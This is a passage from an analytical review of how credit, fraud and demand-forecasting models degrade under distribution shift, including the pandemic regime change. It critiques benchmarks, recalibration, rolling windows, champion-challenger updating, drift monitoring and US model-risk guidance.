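The two hospital tasks in Wild-Time use the same Boston database as Guo and colleagues, who found much less deterioration in predicting death. One possible reason is that the Wild-Time inputs were only diagnosis and treatment codes from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, while Guo and colleagues also had laboratory results and measurements from the ward. US hospitals switched to the tenth edition in October 2015, in the middle of the test years. A model that relied on the old codes could fail because of the new coding system, even if patients had not changed.

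### Why benchmarks contain few abrupt changes

Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets in which performance declined gradually over time, which ruled out abrupt changes. They excluded a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because performance dropped suddenly, in 2017. A model's score on that dataset was 0.724 when the training data included all years, but 0.357 when it had to predict later years from earlier ones. They also excluded a year of rainfall data because accuracy hardly fell.

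Their reason was that a model can learn a gradual trend and extend it, but a sudden change gives it no trend to extend. They also thought other benchmarks already covered sudden changes, for example by testing a model on a new group of people. Those benchmarks do cover sudden changes in a sense, but developers who expect to move a model to a new hospital can train it on several hospitals first, whereas nobody before 2020 could train a fraud model on several lockdowns.

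Including only datasets with a performance drop makes sense for comparing methods, since a method's benefit can only be seen where there is a drop to reduce. But because datasets without a drop were excluded, the average drop does not estimate how much a typical model declines. It also does not measure the effect of a regime change.

Many datasets have no dates, and others have dates too imprecise for some tests across time. To protect patients' privacy, the Boston hospital's records give dates only in three-year blocks, so researchers cannot split them at March 2020. *TabReD* (2024) reports that, of 53 existing datasets that may contain changes over time, only 15 have the timestamps needed for a test on later records. These datasets are of the kind that banks and hospitals use, with one row per case. TabReD adds new datasets with timestamps, from data-science competitions and a large technology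 company.

Even a benchmark with dated records usually has only one test period for each dataset. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compares ways of splitting the TabReD data. With the original split by date, the standard deviation of XGBoost's score was at most 0.0008 on each of eight datasets. If that figure comes from repeated training runs, as such figures usually do, it measures the uncertainty about one method in one period and is almost no guide to how the score would vary between periods.

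### Shifts between groups of people

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected 15 tasks from areas such as finance, health and education, and split the data for each by a characteristic other than time. For example, a model might learn from voters in some regions and predict for voters in another.

The task closest to lending uses FICO data on home-equity credit lines, which are loans secured on the borrower's house. Gardner and colleagues split the borrowers by an outside company's estimate of their risk, trained models on one group and tested them on the other. Accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on the second group. This split resembles a lender moving into a riskier or safer market, whereas in a recession the same borrowers become riskier.

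Across the 15 tasks, the drop ranged from about 1 to 34 points. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant drop, so these figures cannot show how common large drops are either.

Of the 19 methods compared, none consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and the similar CatBoost. Methods designed for robustness often narrowed the gap between the old and new groups, but they did so by doing worse on the old group rather than better on the new one. A bank that judged a method by the size of the gap could end up with a less accurate model.

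Methods that did well on the old group also tended to do well on the new one, with a correlation of 0.81. That fits the French fraud data, in which LightGBM declined most but was still the best at ranking later payments. The correlation is probably less useful for choosing a model than it seems, because it pools all the tasks. Some tasks are easy for every method in both groups, which would produce a correlation even if the methods' ranking changed completely within each task.

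Accuracy fell most where the outcome's overall frequency had changed most. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy on the old group and the size of this change together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new one. This is partly due to how accuracy is calculated. If defaults rise from 10% to 40%, the accuracy of a model that always predicts repayment falls from 90% to 60%, even though the model never ranked borrowers. The 23-point drop for home-equity loans therefore does not by itself show that models ranked borrowers poorly. Methods designed for this kind of change, called label shift, did not help and often made accuracy worse on both groups.

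### Models pretrained on other data

Another way to deal with a short history is to use a model already trained on other people's data. Developers pretrain a time-series model, often called a foundation model, on a very large collection of past series. A user then gives it the recent values of a new series and gets a forecast without further training. Developers can pretrain models on collections of tables in a similar way.

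Such a model is meant to learn from many more conditions than any one firm has faced. Whether it does depends on how many separate shocks the collection contains, which may be far fewer than its number of series. Ten thousand share prices from 2010 to 2025 all come from the same 15 years of financial markets. Series on electricity, weather and hospital visits add other kinds of sudden change, which might help a model adjust faster after a jump. They seem less likely to have helped a bank predict in December 2019 what a lockdown would do to card fraud. Tables also often lack dates, and a model cannot learn how default risks change from year to year if the years aren't recorded.

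In August 2026, the Office of Financial Research, a US government bureau that monitors risks to the financial system, published a comparison of forecasting methods on 25 financial datasets. Its *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) summarises the work by Jeremiah Bejarano and six co-authors, who tested six deep-learning methods, two hybrids, three classical statistical methods and a historical average. The figures in the table are medians. $R^2$ measures improvement on the historical average, where zero means no improvement and one means a perfect forecast.

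| Method | $R^2$, funding spreads | $R^2$, asset returns |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.569 | −0.038 |
| Hybrid | 0.621 | −0.025 |
| Deep learning | 0.624 | −0.029 |

The newer methods were best at forecasting funding spreads, which are price gaps that tend to widen when financial firms find it hard to borrow. The article describes the improvement as a doubling of accuracy. Compared with classical methods, $R^2$ rose by much less than that, although the typical forecast error fell by almost 30%. No group of methods beat the historical average at forecasting returns on shares, bonds and currencies.

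The article attributes the success with spreads to recurring patterns, such as funding pressure at the end of each quarter, so the result supports flexible methods where past patterns repeat. The article has no separate figures for 2020 and does not identify any of the methods as pretrained, so it does not show how they would perform in a regime change or whether pretraining would help.

Tests of pretrained models are prone to leakage, in which information from the test gets into the training data. *FinCast* (2025) introduces a model pretrained on financial series and warns that general-purpose models may have been trained on some of the test data, which would inflate their scores. FinCast's developers excluded their 3,632 test series from pretraining. They report a squared error 20% lower than that of existing models, though they measured this themselves.

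Even when the test series are left out of the training data, the training data can still cover the test period. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on the prices of 900 shares up to the end of 2021 and tests it on 100 other shares in March 2020. The training data already include the same crash in the first 900 shares. If prices follow a recognisable pattern in the weeks before the crash, a flexible model can use it to predict roughly what comes next. In the notation used earlier, only the noise $e_{it}$ is new, because the common shock $u_t$ also affected the training data.

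A good score on 2020 from such a model would therefore be weak evidence about the next crisis. A cleaner test would use a model whose pretraining data ends in December 2019 and includes no later revisions or adjustments. Researchers could also test existing models only on data from after their release. But that test would cover only the conditions that have occurred since then, and if those months were calm, it would have the same weakness as our lender's test on loans from 2017. *It's TIME* (2026), a new benchmark, aims to match real-world forecasting tasks more closely.

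## Trials of remedies: newer data, longer data and faster updating

When conditions change, a lender has to decide how far back its training data should go. More months of data reduce random error, but the older data reflect conditions that no longer hold.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and learns at once which of them are bad. Its default rate has been 4% for years, then jumps to 6%. One month later, an average over the last 12 months contains eleven old months and one new one, so it comes out at about 4.2%, or 1.8 percentage points too low. The latest month alone doesn't have this bias, but with only 1,000 loans its standard error is 0.75 points. For a window of $w$ months, $n$ loans a month, a jump of $\Delta$ and a default rate near $p$, the two sources of error combine as

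$$\text{error}^2\approx\Big(\Delta\,\frac{w-1}{w}\Big)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{nw}.$$

The table gives the typical error in percentage points, first if the rate stays at 6% and then if it drops back to 4% the following month.

| Loans a month | Window | Error if the rise lasts | Error if it was temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 months | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 12 months | 2.0 | 0.8 |
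| 50 | 1 month | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The longer window is better for a lender with 50 loans a month, whether or not the rise lasts. For the larger lender, the better window depends on whether the rise lasts, which no window can show after one month. The one-month window has a lower average squared error for this lender only if the rise has more than about a 61% chance of lasting.

A short window can help with any kind of shift, including concept shift, but only once outcomes from the new conditions have arrived. Instacart could cut its window to ten days because it learned quickly whether an item was in stock. But a short window also increases random error and drops old conditions from the data. A lender that always trains on the latest 12 months will have no recession in its data a year after the recession ends. Its model may also respond to changes that soon reverse, as Upstart's executives thought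 theirs had in 2025.

### Recalibration

A lender can also keep its model and correct only the probabilities. The simplest correction adds the same constant $c$ to every borrower's log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=c+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. If the average rate moves from 4% to 6%, the odds go from 0.042 to 0.064, a factor of 1.53. For a borrower with a 10% risk, the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.170, which makes the new risk about 14.5%. A 2% risk becomes about 3%. Multiplying the probabilities by 1.5 would give similar figures for these two borrowers, but would turn an 80% risk into 120%.

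Because borrowers differ in risk, a factor calculated from the averages is slightly off, so in practice the lender searches for the $c$ that makes the average prediction match the new default rate. In the earlier example, three equal groups had predicted risks of 1%, 3% and 8%, and a recession doubled every group's default rate. Multiplying the odds by $c = 2.14$ gives 2.1%, 6.2% and 15.7%, close to the true 2%, 6% and 16%.

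If the middle group's rate rises to 12% and the riskiest group's only to 10%, as in the variant with the waiters, the average is still 8%, so recalibration produces the same predictions. A lender that checked only the average would think it had fixed the problem, but it would understate the middle group's risk by half and overstate the riskiest group's by more than half.

Recalibration therefore suits label shift, and common shocks that raise everyone's odds by about the same factor. It needs little data because it estimates only one number, and 60 defaults among 1,000 loans are enough for a rough correction. A separate constant for each occupation would correct some concept shift, but 60 defaults spread over ten occupations leave about six in each, so each default rate could be measured only to within about 40%. Recalibration also needs outcomes from the new period, and the lender has to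 repeat it when conditions change again.

### French electricity demand in the first lockdown

Electricity forecasters learn the true demand almost immediately, which makes their work a favourable case for fast updating. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, compared several ways of adapting a model of the kind that their employer, the utility EDF, uses. They trained it on half-hourly French demand from January 2012 to August 2019. It adds up separate smooth curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and so on:

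$$y_t=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_{t,j})+\varepsilon_t.$$

Their main method keeps the curves but lets a multiplier on each one change over time. With $f(x_t)$ for the list of curve values and $\theta_t$ for the multipliers,

$$y_t=\theta_t^{\top}f(x_t)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t.$$

A Kalman filter, a standard procedure for tracking a changing quantity, adjusts the multipliers after each forecast error. The assumed variance of $\eta_t$ controls the size of the adjustments. If it is small, the filter treats most errors as noise. A larger variance makes the forecasts respond faster, but they also follow random fluctuations. Since there are only ten multipliers, far fewer than the coefficients in the curves, a few days of data can improve them.

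Fine-tuning, the main alternative, starts from all the old coefficients and moves them a limited distance towards values that fit the new data. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of demand.

| Method | Sept 2019–15 March 2020 | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not updated | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, multipliers assumed constant | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
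| Kalman filter, speed tuned on earlier years | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Same filter, with a break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Correction from Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter with a break cut the error in the first month by more than 40%, although the error was still about twice its normal level. By the second period it was close to normal. Some of the recovery required no updating, because the original model's inputs included demand one day and one week earlier, so its forecasts fell as demand did.

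The third and fourth rows differ only in the break, which allowed the filter to make a very large change on one date. Obst and colleagues had fitted the filter's normal speed to data from 2012–2019, when demand patterns changed slowly, and at that speed it adapted too slowly in March 2020. So a short history can affect the updating rule as well as the model. The researchers set the break by hand at March 16, the day before the official lockdown, because behaviour had already changed. A forecaster working at the time would have had to decide that day to add the break.

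Italy had locked down a week before France. Obst and colleagues measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed, scaled the changes to French demand and added them to the French model. This was the only correction that used data from another country's lockdown. In the first two days of the French lockdown, its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the original model and 2,674 for the filter with a break. But Italian demand recovered sooner, and from mid-April the corrected forecasts were about twice as far off as the uncorrected ones.

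The weighted mix gave more weight to forecasts that had recently improved it. It included a forecast from the original model run as if every day were a Saturday. That forecast did badly by itself, with a first-month error of 6.09%, but it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, so adding it lowered the mix's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. Obst and colleagues included it partly because they had seen that weekday demand under lockdown looked like Saturday demand, so the improvement depends partly on hindsight.

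They also used measured temperatures rather than weather forecasts, which makes every method look more accurate than it would be in daily use. Still, this is good evidence that fast updating can correct for much of a concept shift when outcomes arrive within a day. It is much weaker evidence about lending, where outcomes can take 24 months.

### Monthly competitions between credit models

In a champion–challenger system, a lender keeps using its current model, the champion, while it trains challengers on newer data. If a challenger does better in a test, it replaces the champion. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, simulated such a system on three sets of loans. In each new period they trained logistic regressions, random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks, each once on all the data since a fixed start date and once on a rolling window that dropped old loans as new ones arrived.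 They then compared these challengers with the champion on the latest loans with known outcomes and used the winner for the next period.

The table shows AUROC. A period is a month for the personal and two-wheeler loans and a quarter for the business loans.

| Loans | First period | Twelfth period, original model | Twelfth period, updated champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loans, Lending Club (US) | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
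| Small-business loans (US) | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Two-wheeler loans (India) | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

Amed and colleagues describe the system as stopping the decline in performance. That fits the first two rows, but for the Indian loans it recovered only half of the loss. (Their summary table gives an AUROC of 0.725 for the updated champion on these loans, but the monthly results and the stated gain of about three points both point to 0.628.)

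The gains are fairly credible because the researchers chose each champion on one set of loans and tested it on later ones. After the first period, the champion came from the rolling window in 22 of 33 cases and from the window with a fixed start date in the other 11. For the Indian loans, the winning method also changed from a random forest to XGBoost.

The personal-loan outcomes end in December 2019 and the business-loan data in 2004, so these results show that updating helps against fairly gradual drift, but not that it would have helped in March 2020. With outcomes measured over 12 months, a competition between models in April 2020 would have picked the one that best suited the conditions of 2019, and loans made under lockdown could not have affected the choice until spring 2021.

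Frequent competitions between models can correct gradual covariate or concept shift, as long as outcomes arrive faster than conditions change. They take computing and staff time, since someone should check each new champion before the lender uses it to decide on loans. Amed and colleagues report only measures of classification and ranking, so a lender would need to check the predicted probabilities separately.

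### Finding the old loans that resemble new ones

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, tried to make better use of old loan records without waiting for new outcomes. They first trained a classifier to tell old loans from new ones by their inputs, much as Lucas and colleagues had done to tell days of card payments apart. Old loans that the classifier mistakes for new ones resemble the new loans, and finding them requires no information about who defaulted.

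They used Lending Club loans, training on those from January 2018 to June 2019 and testing on those from July 2019 to September 2020. The classifier told the two periods apart with an AUROC of 0.968, so the inputs had changed a lot. They then tried three ways of using its output. The first gave more weight to old loans that resembled new ones. The second discarded the old loans that least resembled new ones. The third trained on all the old loans but used only the most similar ones for validation, which was used to determine when to stop training.

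| Method | AUROC on later loans |
|---|---|
| All old loans, ordinary cross-validation | 0.7237 |
| Weighting by similarity | 0.7202 |
| Discarding the least similar quarter | 0.7315 |
| Training on all, validating on the most similar 40% | 0.7327 |

The best result is 0.009 above ordinary cross-validation, which is probably too favourable. For each of the second and third methods, Qian and colleagues tried 20 cut-offs and reported the one that scored best on the test loans. A lender would have to choose the cut-off before knowing the outcomes.

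The test also excludes most of the 1.16 million loans. The researchers kept only the 276,685 that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off. A loan from early 2020 could be in that group only if the borrower repaid it very early or stopped paying almost at once. Some of the difference between old and new loans may therefore come from this selection rather than from a change in applicants. Some of the old loans' outcomes also came after June 2019, so a lender training a model then would not have had all these labels.

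The poor result for weighting is not strong evidence against importance weighting, because Qian and colleagues used the wrong weights. They weighted each old loan by $q$, the classifier's estimate of the probability that the loan is new, but the correct weight is proportional to $q/(1-q)$. For two old loans with $q$ of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights they used differ by a factor of nine instead of 81. Correct weights might have done no better, because the two periods were so easy to tell apart that a few old loans would have dominated the training.

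At best, these methods help with covariate shift, since they leave the old outcomes as they were.

### Monitoring while outcomes are unknown

Qian and colleagues mention two measures that lenders often monitor, the KS statistic and the population stability index (PSI). KS requires outcomes but PSI doesn't. If $a_k$ is the old share of cases in category $k$ and $b_k$ the new share,

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_k (b_k-a_k)\ln\frac{b_k}{a_k}.$$

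When online purchases rise from 20% to 60% of the total, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.72, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large change. A card company could calculate the PSI on the first day of a lockdown.

The population stability index (PSI) measures changes in a model's inputs, so neither an alarm nor the lack of one shows whether the model's predictions are still accurate. The week after restaurants close, applications from waiters may look exactly like those from the week before, so PSI stays at zero even if the applicants are now more likely to default. Tracking the distribution of the model's scores has the same weakness, because identical inputs produce identical scores.

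Automatically retraining a model when an input alarm goes off also adds no new information about risk, because all the labels still come from the old period. The table shows when a lender would get each type of information about loans made in March 2020.

| Information | Available from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Application data | March 2020 | Does not show changed risk behind similar applications |
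| 30 days late within 3 months | June 2020 | Includes temporary trouble and misses paused payments |
| 90 days late within 12 months | March 2021 | Misses later defaults |
| Default within 24 months | March 2022 | Too late for most decisions |

Missed payments on older loans gave an earlier signal, in April 2020, but they didn't show whether new applicants were riskier. Amed and colleagues used the 30-day measure as the outcome for the Indian loans and the 90-day measure for Lending Club. Using these measures makes updating faster, but the model then predicts something slightly different from what the lender cares about.

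Suppose that in normal times 30 of every 1,000 borrowers are late within three months, and half of these 30 eventually default. Another 25 of the remaining 970 also default, so the total is 40, or 4%. If the number of early late payers then doubles to 60 and the default rates in both groups stay the same, the lender should expect about 54 defaults, or 5.4%. It can make this estimate almost two years before the final outcomes are known. But if most of the extra late payers are waiting for a delayed benefit payment, perhaps only a quarter of the 60 will default. The total would then be about 39, slightly below the normal 40.

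The link between early late payments and default can change, which is a form of concept shift. Forbearance also hides missed payments. A lender can reduce both problems by tracking several early signs, including requests for payment holidays and late payments on other debts.

### Using pandemic records in a longer history

*Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) reports that most organisations either excluded 2020 and 2021 from their training data or included them without adjustment. Excluding those years discards rare evidence about abrupt change, while including them unadjusted mixes differences between borrowers with the effects of pandemic relief.

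Breeden, who works for the modelling firm Deep Future Analytics, proposes a third option, based on a method from epidemiology. An age-period-cohort model separates the age of a loan $a$, its vintage $v$ and the calendar date $t$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=F(a)+G(v)+H(t).$$

Here $P$ is the chance that a loan becomes 60 days late for the first time in a given month. $F$ describes how risk changes as loans age, $G$ describes the quality of each vintage, and $H$ describes the conditions that affect all loans on the same date. $H$ corresponds to the common shock $u_t$, on the log-odds scale. Breeden estimates it from defaults because unemployment predicted payments poorly while relief was in place.

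A loan's age $a$ is always the date $t$ minus the vintage $v$. For any number $c$, the lender could therefore add $ca$ to $F$, add $cv$ to $G$ and subtract $ct$ from $H$ without changing any prediction. If $F$ is adjusted to match, a steadily improving economy in which each vintage is worse than the last fits the data exactly as well as a stable economy with stable vintages.

Breeden settles this by assuming that $H$ has no long-run trend. He considers this most appropriate for histories that cover more than one recession, as his mortgage data do. It would be a bad assumption for a lender with loans only from 2012 to 2019, because the US economy improved for most of that time. The method would attribute some of that improvement to loan age and vintage.

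He next puts $F$ and $H$ into the credit model as fixed amounts, called offsets:

$$\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}=F(a)+H(t)+\sum_j c_j s_{ij}+\sum_v\beta_v\delta(v).$$

The $s_{ij}$ are borrower $i$'s credit score, debt-to-income ratio and other inputs, and the last term allows for differences between vintages. The data contain one row per loan per month. Because the offsets account for unusually bad or good months, the coefficients $c_j$ should reflect only differences between borrowers in the same month. In principle, this lets a lender learn from 2020 without concluding that everyone had become safer or riskier.

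Breeden tested this on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from Fannie Mae, one of the two large companies that buy and guarantee US home loans. He trained a logistic regression on each two-year period and tested it on the others. The table, from his March 2025 draft, gives the Gini coefficient (twice AUROC minus one) without and then with the offsets.

| Trained on | Tested on 2016–17 | 2018–19 | 2020–21 | 2022–23 |
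|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| 2018–19 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| 2020–21 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| 2022–23 | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.54 |

The gains for 2020–21 are very large, but they probably don't support Breeden's claim that the offsets improve training by helping the model learn stable differences between borrowers. If he were right, the models trained on pandemic data should have gained the most, because those were the data that needed adjusting. The models trained on the calm years 2016–17 gained just as much.

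A likelier explanation is that the offsets help during the test. As Breeden points out, adding $H(t)$ to every loan in a month can't change the ranking within that month. But it does change the ranking when the test pools several months. Suppose 2 of 1,000 borrowers default in one month and 20 of 1,000 in the next. A model that gave all borrowers in the same month the same risk, but a higher risk in the second month, would have an AUROC of 0.71 on the two months combined. Breeden doesn't say whether he calculated the Gini coefficients on pooled months, but the pattern of results is consistent with pooling.

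Breeden also used the actual $H(t)$ in every test, including for months after the training period. He calls this an ideal scenario. A lender making a real forecast would have had to predict these values, as with the perfect-foresight mortgage models in Kiefer and Mayock's study.

The third row is the fairest test of whether the method makes pandemic data useful, because it shows models trained on 2020–21 data and tested on other years. The offsets changed the Gini coefficient by +0.01, −0.03 and −0.01, which is no clear benefit. The adjusted pandemic model scored lower than models trained on the test periods themselves, with 0.59 against 0.65 for 2016–17 and 0.53 against 0.60 for 2018–19, although the draft claims it performed better in all periods. Breeden reports larger benefits on car loans, cards and personal loans, but from banks' private data that others cannot check.

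The idea may still be sound for shocks that affect all borrowers' odds alike, and Breeden found no significant difference in $H$ between credit-score groups. But it needs a long history and a defensible assumption about the trend, and it can't correct a change in ranking that relief caused within the same month.

### Preparing for conditions that the data do not contain

Every method described so far, except the use of Italian data, needs records from the new conditions. A lender can collect older data before a crisis, but models trained on mixed years still made large errors in Kiefer and Mayock's study. The lender has to make assumptions about conditions that have never occurred.

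In a stress scenario, the lender states its assumptions openly. It might assume that unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by 20%, then calculate its losses. The calculation is weak where it relies on an estimate of how unemployment affects defaults. With only five calm years of data, as in the earlier example, that estimate may even have the wrong sign, so the calculated loss looks precise but has almost no evidence behind it.

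It is often more useful to start from a loss and work out what default rate would cause it, because this doesn't require an estimate of how unemployment affects defaults. Suppose a lender's interest income exceeds its funding and running costs by 6% of its loans each year, and it loses 60% of the balance when a borrower defaults. Leaving aside the interest lost on bad loans, it breaks even when 10% default in a year. If it expects 4% to default, the rate can reach two and a half times that before the lender loses money. The two-year default rate on US purchase mortgages was 3.4 times as high for loans from 2007 as for loans from 2004, so the lender's margin would not cover a deterioration on that scale.

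Scenarios can represent any kind of shift, including one that changes the ranking, if the lender assumes different effects for different groups. They should also include unexpectedly low defaults, like those of 2020. To prepare for a scenario, the lender has to hold capital that earns less, or make fewer loans, to guard against something that may not happen. A scenario can cover only what somebody thought of, so a bank that had planned for a pandemic in 2019 might still have left out payment holidays.

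People can also step in when a model fails. FICO's analysts advised banks to raise their alert threshold within the first months of the pandemic, and Obst and colleagues report that experts had to correct French demand forecasts in the first weeks of lockdown. A person can use a government announcement on the day it comes out, long before any label arrives. This can help with concept shift that input checks miss, such as the shift caused by restaurant closures.

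The disadvantage is that nobody has tested the correction. Staff may overreact or favour some customers, and a temporary rule may stay in place because no one remembers to remove it. A bank can limit these risks by deciding in advance who may override a model and when an override expires. It should also record what the unchanged model would have predicted, to find out whether the override helped.

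### Minimum histories and US guidance

Regulators can require a minimum amount of history, such as the five years of default data in the international capital rules that Düllmann and Scheule described in 2003. This stops a bank from basing its capital on one good year. But five years of data may include no recession, as in the US from 2015 to 2019, and five years is also too short to estimate well how strongly borrowers tend to default together. A stricter rule would also require the data to include a downturn, although the next downturn might not resemble the last.

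US guidance, by contrast, sets no minimum number of years of data. In April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a new text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which sets no prescriptive requirements. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it covers statistical models and most machine learning but not generative AI or AI agents. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

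The guidance mentions out-of-time testing as one possible test. It also describes monitoring for changes in clients and market conditions, and suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model whose results deviate from expectations. Banks are also expected to consider risks across models, such as reliance on the same data, which was one of Gensler and Bailey's concerns. However, a bank could follow all of this with a model trained and tested entirely on data from an economic expansion, because none of the listed tests requires the out-of-time period to include different conditions.

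The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the regulators, also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were already asking banks how they used AI in lending and were assessing that use under existing frameworks.

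A bank that needs to change a model within days may not have time to validate it before use, as banks generally do. The new guidance accepts this when the business need is urgent. In such cases, it recommends telling users about the model's limitations and considering controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.
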